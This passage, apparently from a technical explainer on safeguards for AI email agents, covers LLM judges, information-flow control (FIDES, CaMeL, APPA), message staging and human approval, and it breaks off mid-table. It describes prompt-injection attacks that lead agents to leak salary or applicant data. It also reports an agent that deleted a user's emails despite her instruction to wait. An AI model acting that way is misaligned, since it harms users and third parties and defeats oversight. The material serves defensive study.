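3. It writes a reason and labels the run "safe" or "unsafe".

The judge is a small model with about 4 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on more than 20,000 synthetic runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward a valid format, the right policy and the right label. The reward doesn't depend on the written reason, so a correct label can come with a poor explanation.

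They tested it on 7,369 recorded runs from six benchmarks, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the judge catches. RePolicy averaged 88.15 out of 100, compared with 84.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 19 other systems. The small model scored 58.47 before training. Removing the policy-selection step lowered RePolicy's average to 85.83.

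These averages are less impressive when compared with those of a program that labels every run "unsafe". Such a program has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of runs that are unsafe. Almost three-quarters of the test runs were unsafe, and the program would average about 79.8 across the six benchmarks. On one of them, OpenAgentSafety, it would score 79.1, compared with 62.79 for RePolicy. The result on ATBench is much better evidence, because half of that benchmark's 1,000 runs were safe and RePolicy's score of 99.40 corresponds to only about six wrong labels.

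Most real email is harmless, so even a false alarm rate of a few percent would matter. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 emails are bad, and a judge catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 200 good emails along with nine or ten bad ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a high score on a benchmark full of unsafe runs isn't enough to establish how useful the judge would be in an office. Jiang and colleagues tested only recorded runs, and they advise against using RePolicy as the sole safeguard where the stakes are high.

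#### When the judge makes the same mistake

Suppose an attacker claims in an email that Tom has agreed to send the salary list to the new auditors, and the agent writes to them as a result. A judge that reads the complete record also reads the attacker's email, so the same lie may lead it to treat sending the list as part of an agreed plan.

The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(judge fails, given that the agent failed)

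If the agent and the judge each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. If the judge fails whenever the agent does, both fail in 10% of cases, and the judge catches none of the agent's errors. Using the same model for both jobs probably makes shared failures more likely.

One remedy is to give the judge less information. *MAS-Guard* (2026) divides the work among several judges, each of which receives only the part of an event relevant to its task. One looks for instructions in tool output, and another checks whether the proposed operation advances the user's task.

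For email, a company could give a judge model only Tom's request and the finished message. The attacker's email about the auditors wouldn't reach the judge unless the finished message quoted it, and the judge could flag that Tom hadn't asked for salaries to be sent anywhere. But without the inbox and the files, it couldn't check whether the figures in the message are correct. A company that wants both checks would need a second judge with access to those sources.

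### Who may read what the agent has used?

With *information-flow control*, software labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness and its permitted readers, passes the labels on to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before the agent acts. It doesn't try to understand the message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built by Microsoft researchers. FIDES has two basic rules.

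The software lets an agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. If the planning model has read a stranger's email, the software treats any action the model then proposes as untrusted, because the stranger may have suggested it.

**Authorised readers.** Let R be the resolved recipients of a message and S the people allowed to read everything that went into it. The rule is:

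allow the message only if R ⊆ S

This rule can catch the mistake that every recipient check in the earlier table missed. If only Tom's finance colleagues may read the third-quarter figures, then S doesn't include Anna Kovacs at the supplier, and the software blocks the email even though Tom writes to her regularly.

#### A brief made from two files

When a message draws on several sources, S contains only the people who may read all of them. One of Kravchenko and colleagues' tests asks an agent to combine a personnel file and a finance file about a merger, send the brief to the finance chief and copy in the controller. Suppose the files have these readers:

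- personnel file: {HR director, finance chief}
- finance file: {finance chief, controller}

The brief's readers are the people in both sets:

S = {HR director, finance chief} ∩ {finance chief, controller} = {finance chief}

The finance chief may therefore receive the brief. The controller has access to the finance file but may not receive the brief, because it also contains material from the personnel file. An email addressed to both breaks the rule, so the agent has to send it to the finance chief alone.

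The calculation is only as accurate as the labels. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Under these labels, forwarding a thread to a new colleague breaks the readers rule even when nobody would mind.

The labels can also be too broad. A language model mixes its inputs, and nobody can yet reliably trace which input each part of the output came from. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. A brief that takes only a harmless project code from the personnel file is therefore as restricted as the whole file.

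#### Hiding emails from the planner

If FIDES simply applied the first rule, an agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it opened the inbox. It therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. If Tom asks for a summary of his three latest emails to go to Anna Keller, and gives her address, the run goes roughly like this:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. The software stores the untrusted text under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.
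2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable. The software stores the summary under another name.
3. The planner calls the sending tool with Anna's address and the name of the summary. The software inserts the text just before it makes the call.

A hostile email can still distort the summary, but it can't make the planner add a recipient.

The planner sometimes needs information from an email to choose its next step. It can open the variable that holds the email, but its context then becomes untrusted. FIDES can instead have a second model read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker might still change that answer, but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

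FIDES doesn't track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails Anna only when a secret report mentions redundancies, she learns something about the report from getting the email, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid too many ordinary actions.

#### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. The planner was GPT-4o, now an old model. The "basic agent" in the table puts everything it reads directly into the planner's context, and the last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

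| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace, including email | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on. The researchers inspected them and decided that none was a real breach.

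A system that refuses every tool call would also stop every attack, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, so completion rates matter just as much. On workspace tasks, hiding the emails recovered much of the completion rate that the basic agent lost under the rules, but FIDES still completed only about half the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the first rule prevents. With the o1 model, FIDES completed 64.5% of the workspace tasks.

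In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. An agent without such rules would need a person to approve its consequential actions, so its higher completion rate depends on human help that the benchmark doesn't count. Their agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and rules in advance. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES.

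The tests applied the rules to email less strictly than the two definitions suggest. An email could pass by satisfying *either* rule, except that the readers rule also failed any message containing an untrusted link. A planner that had read nothing untrusted could send data to someone outside S, because the researchers assumed that the user wanted this. That assumption suits a user who deliberately sends the figures to an outside accountant, but it could also let the figures go to the wrong Anna. A company that worries more about accidents should always require R ⊆ S and accept that Tom will need an exception for the accountant.

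### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a second model without tools processes untrusted text. Every value has a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks this record before each tool call.

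CaMeL's planner writes the program before any emails are read, so an email can affect which branch runs but can't add a new step. For the same reason, CaMeL is poorly suited to requests like "do what my manager's email asks". FIDES can open the email and then act under tighter restrictions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering and two prompt-based defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems like FIDES and CaMeL lose up to 30% of task completion on that benchmark.

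Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. The user wants a summary sent to Julie on Slack. The database contains a hidden instruction to send the applicants' data to ruth@email.com as well. The first two agents treat this text as untrusted and don't act on it. But the coordinating agent pastes the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats it as a trusted instruction and adds a send_email call to Ruth.

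To fix this, the researchers pass untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, with its labels attached. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. The researchers had switched off all rules about permitted readers, so the experiment tested only the separation between planning and reading, not how well CaMeL would protect a personnel file.

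### APPA and the problem of reading too much

In a system that labels a whole conversation, each file the agent reads can only shrink the set of permitted readers. Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra (APPA) is designed to keep the agent useful after that set shrinks.

In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, the agent confirms that Alice Chen's HR record is on file, then sends a routine update to the whole company. A simple label check would block the email because the agent has read Alice's record, even though the update contains nothing about her.

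APPA lets the agent read Alice's record in a separate branch, which starts with the conversation so far and its existing restrictions. The branch can return only a value of a fixed type, such as a yes or no or a number within set limits, and the software discards the rest. If the company's policy permits that value to leave the branch, the main conversation keeps its wider set of readers. The record stays out of the update, although a manipulated branch could still return "yes" when the answer is "no".

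APPA also checks the effect of a tool call before it runs. Some tools read and send in one step, such as one that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to outside lawyers. A check of only what the agent had already read would miss the problem. APPA takes the ledger's restrictions into account first and blocks the call before the tool reads anything. When it refuses a call, it lists permitted ways to proceed, such as removing personal details or getting approval for that exact email.

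Kravchenko and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks, including a set of 20 office scenarios they designed themselves:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded against APPA | Tasks completed with APPA |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 0 of 720 runs | 64.2–76.7% |
| The researchers' office scenarios | 0 of 600 runs | 88–90% |

With one of the models, completion of the office tasks dropped to 35.0% when the researchers removed the suggested remedies and to 56.5% when they removed the branches. No attacks succeeded in either case.

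On the same office scenarios, two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% of tasks, and 26–35% of attacks against them succeeded. The APPA researchers configured FIDES themselves and acknowledge that its policies left out several restrictions the scenarios were built to test, so these results don't fairly rank FIDES against APPA. On AgentThreatBench, both FIDES versions completed more tasks than APPA with the DeepSeek model. But when the researchers' prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions in the material it read, 25–30% of attacks succeeded against the FIDES versions and none against APPA.

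Zero successes in 1,320 independent runs would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But these runs repeat only 44 task designs, so the evidence is weaker.

The researchers left out AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work well on current models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in none of 160 workspace runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. A new system could therefore score perfectly on security in AgentDojo without blocking any attacks.

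### A permitted email can still be wrong

Suppose the agent attaches the second-quarter figures, calls them the third-quarter figures and sends them to the finance chief. The message contains no passwords, and the finance chief is allowed to read every source. The message could pass both FIDES rules.

None of these checks shows that a statement is true, that sending it is wise or that Tom wants it sent. A model judge can compare a number with the spreadsheet and may catch a figure from the wrong quarter, but both the judge and the spreadsheet can be wrong. Costa and colleagues say their work doesn't cover attacks that only change a message's wording. They could require every word to come from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't summarise an outsider's email. A person who reads the email before it is sent may catch some of what these checks miss.

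### When the rules aren't applied

Information-flow control also depends on ordinary software applying the labels everywhere. In January 2026, Microsoft's customers reported that Copilot Chat, the AI assistant in Microsoft 365, was processing emails labelled confidential despite company policies set to prevent this. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

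The fault let Copilot read and summarise the emails, not send them. But an email agent would often search Sent Items to see what Tom has already told Anna. If the software ignores the label on a confidential email there, it may calculate S as if anyone could read the contents, so R ⊆ S will hold for any recipient. A company can test for this by putting a harmless email labelled confidential in every folder and asking the agent to summarise each one.

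## How does staging an email work, and why make it the default?

*Staging* an email means storing the complete message in a pending state, so that creating it and sending it are separate steps. The sending step is called *release*. Recipient, domain and content checks need time to run before release, and anyone who wants to read the email first needs time to do so.

### Four ways to hold a message

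The forms of staging differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Form | If nobody acts | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft that only a person can send | The message stays in Drafts | Any email that Tom didn't choose to send, including one an attacker asked for | Mistakes that Tom overlooks |
| A queue awaiting approval | The message stays pending or expires | The same, with a record of who approved what | Mistakes the approver overlooks, and later changes unless the approval covers exact content |
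| A timed delay with a cancel button | The message goes out | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes made while nobody is watching |
| A dry run | Nothing goes out | Faults in a new agent's setup | Anything that happens after the switch to real sending |

A draft suits an agent that works in Tom's own mailbox, because he can edit the text and press Send as usual. In an approval queue, Tom presses Approve and software sends the message. Several colleagues can share a queue, so it works better for a support address.

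With a timed delay, an email goes out unless someone cancels it, which is a poor safeguard at three in the morning, when the reviewer is probably asleep. A delay can still help if software monitors the queue and, for example, cancels a batch when 200 nearly identical messages build up.

In a dry run, the sending tool only records what it would have sent. Since no one gets a message to reply to, a dry run can't show how the agent handles replies.

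*How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?*, a guide from AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, starts with copying a manager on every email, which is simpler than staging. But the manager then sees a mistake at the same time as the customer.

AgentMail also warns that a draft is an approval step only if the agent can't send on its own. It recommends giving the agent a key that can create, read and update drafts but can't send messages, replies or drafts. A separate approval tool holds the key that can send. Scheduling a draft also requires permission to send, since otherwise an agent could bypass review by scheduling one to go out in five minutes. Gmail's permissions don't separate drafting from sending in this way.

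### Why an instruction to wait isn't enough

A user can also just tell the agent to wait. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

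That had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

Yue's own explanation is that the real inbox was too large and triggered *compaction*, in which an agent compresses its earlier context to make room for more, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She wasn't sure of every detail. She had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but said she might have missed something.

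Reports also differ on the damage. Windows Central writes that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

Yue's rule existed only as text for the model to read, and apparently nothing else would have stopped the model from running the delete command. Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval first. But that rule is also text, so the model could lose or ignore it in the same way.

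If the agent's credential had only allowed it to propose deletions, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Similarly, if Tom's agent can only stage emails and forgets that he asked it to wait, he finds an unexpected message in the queue. A 30-second cancel button would have been little use to Yue, who first had to get to another computer. A dry run can also miss problems. Yue tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, which never triggered the compaction that she blames for the failure.

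### What database engineers already knew

Database engineers had to deal with irreversible actions decades before language models, for example in cash machines. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a *transaction* as a group of actions that must either all take effect ("commit") or all leave no trace ("abort"). He sorted the actions into three kinds:

- *Unprotected* actions don't need undoing, such as writing to a temporary file.
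- *Protected* actions are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts, such as changing a database record.
- *Real* actions are ones that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash.

Gray treated ordinary messages inside a system as protected or unprotected. *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay's later account of Gray's work there, lists messages that leave the database system among the real actions. An email to a supplier is clearly a real action.

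Gray's rule was that a real action must wait until the transaction commits. The system keeps a list of deferred actions and carries them out only once everything else has succeeded. Each action has a name, such as a sequence number, so the system can discard duplicates if a failure forces it to go through the list again. Recent staging systems for agents use much the same method.

Once a mistaken transaction has committed, the system can only run a *compensating transaction*, such as a second payment to someone who was underpaid. Lindsay's example is a missile fired by mistake, where the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". For an email, the compensation is a correction or an apology. Gray's last resort was to send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

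#### The output commit problem

Some fault-tolerant systems save their state periodically and, after a crash, restart from the last saved point. Restarting can't undo output that has already left the system. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer that has printed a character and a cash machine that has paid out. Before such a system sends any output, it must therefore be sure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent that output, which is known as the *output commit problem*.

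Suppose Tom's agent accepts a delivery date of 14 November in an email to Anna Kovacs at the supplier, then crashes before saving anything. After restarting, it has no record of the agreement and may propose the 21st. Staging avoids part of this problem by storing the complete message before sending it. The agent also has to save why it wrote the message and what it still has to do. Each output then has to wait for the save, a delay that Elnozahy and colleagues treat as one of the two main drawbacks.

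#### Tasks that need an answer halfway through

An agent can't hold every email until the end of a task. If Tom asks it to agree on a date with Anna, the agent has to send her an email before she can reply. Gray saw a similar problem in travel booking, where the customer thinks of a trip as one transaction, but each airline and hotel treats its own booking as a complete transaction.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. Either the whole sequence finishes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that was completed.

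Suppose the agent books a meeting room (T₁), emails an invitation to 12 people (T₂) and orders lunch (T₃), but the caterer refuses the order. If Tom calls off the meeting, the agent has to undo two steps:

T₁, T₂, T₃ fails → C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent books a room, emails an invitation to 12 people, and then fails to book the lunch. Cancelling the room may leave no trace, but cancelling the invitation takes a second email to all 12 people, some of whom may already have rearranged their day. The agent can avoid the second email by booking the room and the lunch first and sending the invitation last.

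### Cordon: holding the whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply these ideas to agents. Their software intercepts tool calls before they run and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. Changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace. Messages and other outside actions go into an *outbox*.
2. As the agent works, Cordon records which results each new piece of text or data came from.
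3. When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the recorded sources together.
4. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

The paper writes the condition as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A task (T) may commit only if it satisfies the constraints that apply at the moment of release, none of its outside actions (E) has left yet, and Cordon can still undo the changes to the files it has written (W) and deleted (D). The constraints at time t (C_t) are what the user wants, what the agent is allowed to do and what the company's policy says.

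Checking the task as a whole can catch problems that aren't visible in any single step. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage, reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading logs and notifying the team are both routine, but this message is based on logs that contained a secret.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while stand-ins for existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, prevented 14, detected five too late and missed 26.

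That result is encouraging, but the researchers designed both Cordon and the tasks. They apparently tested each task against only one of the stand-ins, so a company that combined several defences might stop more than 14. Only two of the five kinds of risk, covering 18 tasks, involve data leaving the system, while the others involve changing or deleting files.

The 45 tasks also can't show how often Cordon holds up harmless work, because all of them were risky. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents finished about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other), but these scores don't count interruptions.

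With every request approved, the average risky task took 31.35 seconds with Cordon and 25.55 seconds without it. The approvals evidently came from a script, since the extra 5.8 seconds is hardly enough time for a person to read an email.

Cordon protects only against actions that pass through it and have effects it can observe. It could miss a case like the postmark-mcp package, which added a hidden Bcc inside the mail tool.

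Other designs from 2026 take a similar approach. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets the effects of each unit of work spread only after validation. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that work at the same time or try several approaches at once. If three attempts at a task each produce a reply to Anna, the system should send only the one from the attempt it keeps. Atomix holds irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

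Atomix depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. It can let a reversible outside action happen before the task commits, and then tries to compensate if the task fails. If a developer labelled a sending tool "reversible", as PolicyLayer did, the email could leave before the checks were complete.

### Guarded Commits: approving one exact message

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a person's approval covers. In many agent systems, a person approves an action, but the agent's process holds the credential for carrying it out. The agent could therefore act without the approval, or do something different from what the person saw. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't rule out either possibility.

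AgentMail's sample code shows how this could happen with email. The approval tool sends a draft by its identifier and doesn't check the contents. If the agent's key can update drafts, as AgentMail allows, the agent could change the text after Tom has read it and before he presses Approve.

Bindschaedler and colleagues separate the agent from the power to act. A component called an adapter holds the only credential, and each approval goes into a ledger whose past entries nobody can change. Their main example is merging code into a software project. Applied to email, the adapter would send a message only if all of these are true:

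1. The steps that the software actually took included the required approval.
2. The approver decided under the version of the company's policy, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the task began.
3. The message is identical to the one the person approved.
4. If an automatic rule or an earlier decision replaced a fresh approval, it passed its own checks, and any reuse of a decision has a new ledger entry.

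The third check uses a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from data. In practice, changing even one character produces a different code. If Tom edits the message as he approves it, the ledger stores hashes of the original message, his change and the edited message, and the adapter may send only the edited message. Any later change voids the approval.

The evidence for this design is much more limited than for Cordon. The researchers' path checker gave the right answer on all 999 artificial workflows, some of which had a missing or incorrect approval step. They also converted 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions into the ledger format. For all 252,386 records that included the reviewed text, the software reproduced the text's hash.

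Those tests suggest the record-keeping is feasible, but no agent tried to bypass the adapter, and none of the records were emails. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave it to each company to keep the credential away from the agent. They note that some coding agents can access the user's own credentials when running commands.

They also tested whether an earlier decision could replace a new one. When the software reused decisions only in matching contexts, it skipped 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of reviews of writing suggestions. But for writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's actual decision. A rule that also skipped review of short, low-risk translations did worse, with roughly 63% disagreement in the cases it added. Disagreement isn't proof of error, but these results are a reason not to treat Tom's approval of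 one email as approval of the next.

### One message from start to finish

Here is how the email with the third-quarter figures could pass through a system that combines these ideas. The times are invented.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Composed, 16:02 | The agent calls a staging tool. The software stores the complete message and returns an identifier. |
| Checked, 16:02 | The software resolves the recipients and checks the domains, the text and the attachment. |
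| Held, 16:03 | Tom gets a notice. The agent can still revise the message, but each revision goes back to the checks. |
| Approved, 16:20 | Tom reads the message and approves it. The software stores his name, the time, the hash and an expiry time. |
| Released, 16:21 | The release component recalculates the hash, finds that it matches and passes the message to the email service. |
| Recorded, 16:21 | The software stores the service's response, and adds any later failure notice. |

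The hash should cover the sender, the resolved recipients, the subject, both versions of the body and every attachment. It should leave out fields that legitimately change at release, such as the date. If the software expands mailing lists again just before release, a new member changes the hash, and the message goes back to Tom.

The hash shows that the message hasn't changed since Tom approved it, but he may not have seen all of it. The approval screen therefore has to display the stored message itself, including the full recipient list and the attachments. It also shouldn't load pictures from the web, because loading them could leak data as soon as Tom opens the preview.

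#### An edit after approval

Suppose that at 16:20, just after Tom approves the message, the agent finds a newer spreadsheet and swaps the attachment. The change may be an improvement, but Tom hasn't seen it. The release component calculates a new hash h′, compares it with the approved hash h, and finds:

h′ ≠ h

It refuses to send the message, which returns to the "checked" state. The software can then show Tom just the difference between the two spreadsheets, so he doesn't have to reread everything.

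The hash can't detect a change outside the message. If the email links to a shared document, someone can edit the document without changing the link. For a sensitive document, the software could attach a fixed copy instead.

The situation can also change while a message waits. Anna may write at 18:00 that she already has the figures, and an email released the next morning would then look careless. Gray noted in 1981 that transactions lasting days or weeks were common in applications such as electronic mail, and that existing systems handled them badly. Cordon's rules tie each approval to a time window. An email system could also void an approval when a new message arrives in the same thread.

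### How a crash sends the same email twice

Suppose the email service accepts the message at 16:21, and the release component crashes before recording this. When it restarts, it finds the message still marked "approved" and sends it again. Anna gets the figures twice, which is only a nuisance, but if the email were an order for 500 parts, the supplier might ship 1,000.

Mail servers have long had the same problem among themselves. *Duplicate messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) describes a gap between a receiving server deciding to accept a message and the sending server getting the confirmation. If the connection fails in that gap, both servers treat the message as theirs to deliver. *Re: Processing after the end of DATA* (2010), a post to a mailing list about SMTP, reports that Partridge had seen a receiving server do so much work before confirming that the sender gave up and later sent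 the message again. SMTP therefore requires receiving servers to keep this delay as short as possible.

An *idempotency key* is a unique identifier that lets software recognise a repeated request and ignore it. For Tom's email, the process would be:

1. The release component creates a key from the approval record, stores it and sends it along with the message.
2. The service accepts the message and remembers the key.
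3. The component crashes, restarts and tries again with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns its earlier answer without sending a second email.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also derive the key from the approval record, so each new approval gets a new key. Using the message text alone would cause trouble if Tom wanted to send "Thanks, got it" to the same person twice in one week, because both emails would have the same key.

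The key only works if the service that receives it checks for repeats. Otherwise the component risks either sending a duplicate or failing to deliver the message. Cordon resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete, and it leaves unclear cases for review. An email system could put the key in a hidden header and search Sent Items for it before asking Tom.

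None of this stops the model from writing a second email. If the staging tool responds slowly, the agent may assume it failed and write a slightly different message, which would get its own approval and key. The queue helps here because Tom would see two similar emails to Anna waiting side by side.

### The argument for the default

The case for staging every message unless someone has decided otherwise can be set out like this:

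1. Errors cost less to fix before a message leaves than afterwards.
2. Much of the harm from a bad email falls on recipients and third parties, who had no say in how the sender set up the agent.
3. An agent can search, write and attach files without any power to send.
4. Holding a message for checks costs little compared with the harm it can prevent.
5. So an agent should stage its messages by default, and a separate component should release them.

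The first premise is strongest for confidential data and weakest for small mistakes that a correction can fix. Tom can delete a message with the wrong spreadsheet in a few seconds while it is still staged.

The second premise is why Tom's own tolerance for risk shouldn't settle the matter. It also limits how much asking him can protect other people, because the person approving an email isn't always the one it would harm, as ColonistOne's emails to researchers showed. Staging lets a platform such as iLands count messages to the same stranger before they leave, but the platform has to run that check itself.

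Holding an email back can hurt other people too. A customer may miss a deadline because a reply sat in a queue all weekend. A staging system therefore needs to notify someone when a message is waiting and have a faster route for urgent kinds of email.

The third premise holds for most office work, since Tom can send a finished draft with one click. It is weaker for an agent that handles a conversation, because the agent can't continue until each message is sent. Even then, the component that sends the messages can be separate from the model that writes them.

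The fourth premise depends on what the hold involves. Software can store a message, run its checks and release it within seconds without involving a person. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the overhead of Atomix's wrapper in microseconds. Cordon's control work took 22–23% of running time, excluding waits for approval, but part of that was spent copying files, which staging an email doesn't require. Waiting for Tom takes far longer, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many errors he would catch.

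The argument therefore supports staging by default more strongly than human approval by default. Once a separate component holds the sending credential, the company can change the release rule for routine messages without giving the agent that credential.

Starting with a strict default also makes mistakes easier to correct. Tom will soon notice if too many messages are piling up and can loosen the rule, but he may not learn that an email should have been held until he hears from the supplier.

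## Do people catch bad emails, and when may an agent send without asking?

Holding an email for Tom's approval protects other people only if he notices when something is wrong with it. How often he gets to check an email before it goes out depends on which assistant he uses and how he has set it up.

### What the products do by default

According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email from a linked Gmail account "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check reviews the action, and Claude sends the email without asking unless the check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". A user who wants to see every email before it is sent can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

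That exception now covers many ordinary users. An update of 22 October 2026 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A subscriber who has never changed the settings may therefore have an agent that sends email without asking. Older descriptions can mislead on this point. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* quotes an earlier version of the support page, which described approval as the default and didn't mention Auto mode.

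Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its default setting. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a browser extension whose side panel also starts in Auto mode in the newer version. For "work with real consequences", including "messages sent as you", the guide recommends staying close and reviewing what Claude does, or considering manual approval. This advice applies to any email sent from Tom's own account.

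Claude also has a connector for Microsoft 365, which is separate from Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. The connector gained the ability to send email on 7 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, but members can't use it until a Microsoft administrator has consented and an admin has enabled it for the organisation.

ChatGPT asks before it sends. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), dated June, describes the user's confirmation as a requirement before ChatGPT changes anything in a connected system. But it also lists several settings an administrator may be able to choose from:

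- confirm every read and every write
- confirm writes only
- confirm only important or potentially sensitive actions
- allow broader use, subject to OpenAI's general protections

A company can therefore loosen the confirmation requirement, and it can also limit the "to" field of send_email to approved domains. OpenAI mentions only that field in its example, so a company should test whether the limit also applies to Cc and Bcc.

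Confirmation is harder to get when nobody is at the screen. OpenAI says ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, but warns that an action that works in a chat may need different approval in a scheduled task. Anthropic says recent versions of its coding agent, Claude Code, deny any call that needs approval during an unattended run with no permission mode set, unless the developer has approved it in advance, for example with an "allow" rule. The equivalent for email would be to leave the message staged until someone returns.

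Google's published rules for Gemini are less specific. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a system that makes Gemini ask the user before certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation among Google's rule-based defences. Neither sets out a rule for sending email. Some versions of Gemini may not be able to send it at all. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, Graham Barlow reports getting a reply from Gemini that it couldn't send messages. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the Gmail tools Google offers to outside agents, which create drafts and leave the user to send them.

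### How often do people catch a bad request?

The best figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from coding, not email. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks developers for approval before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

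An experiment gives a more direct answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check. Its published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

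| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
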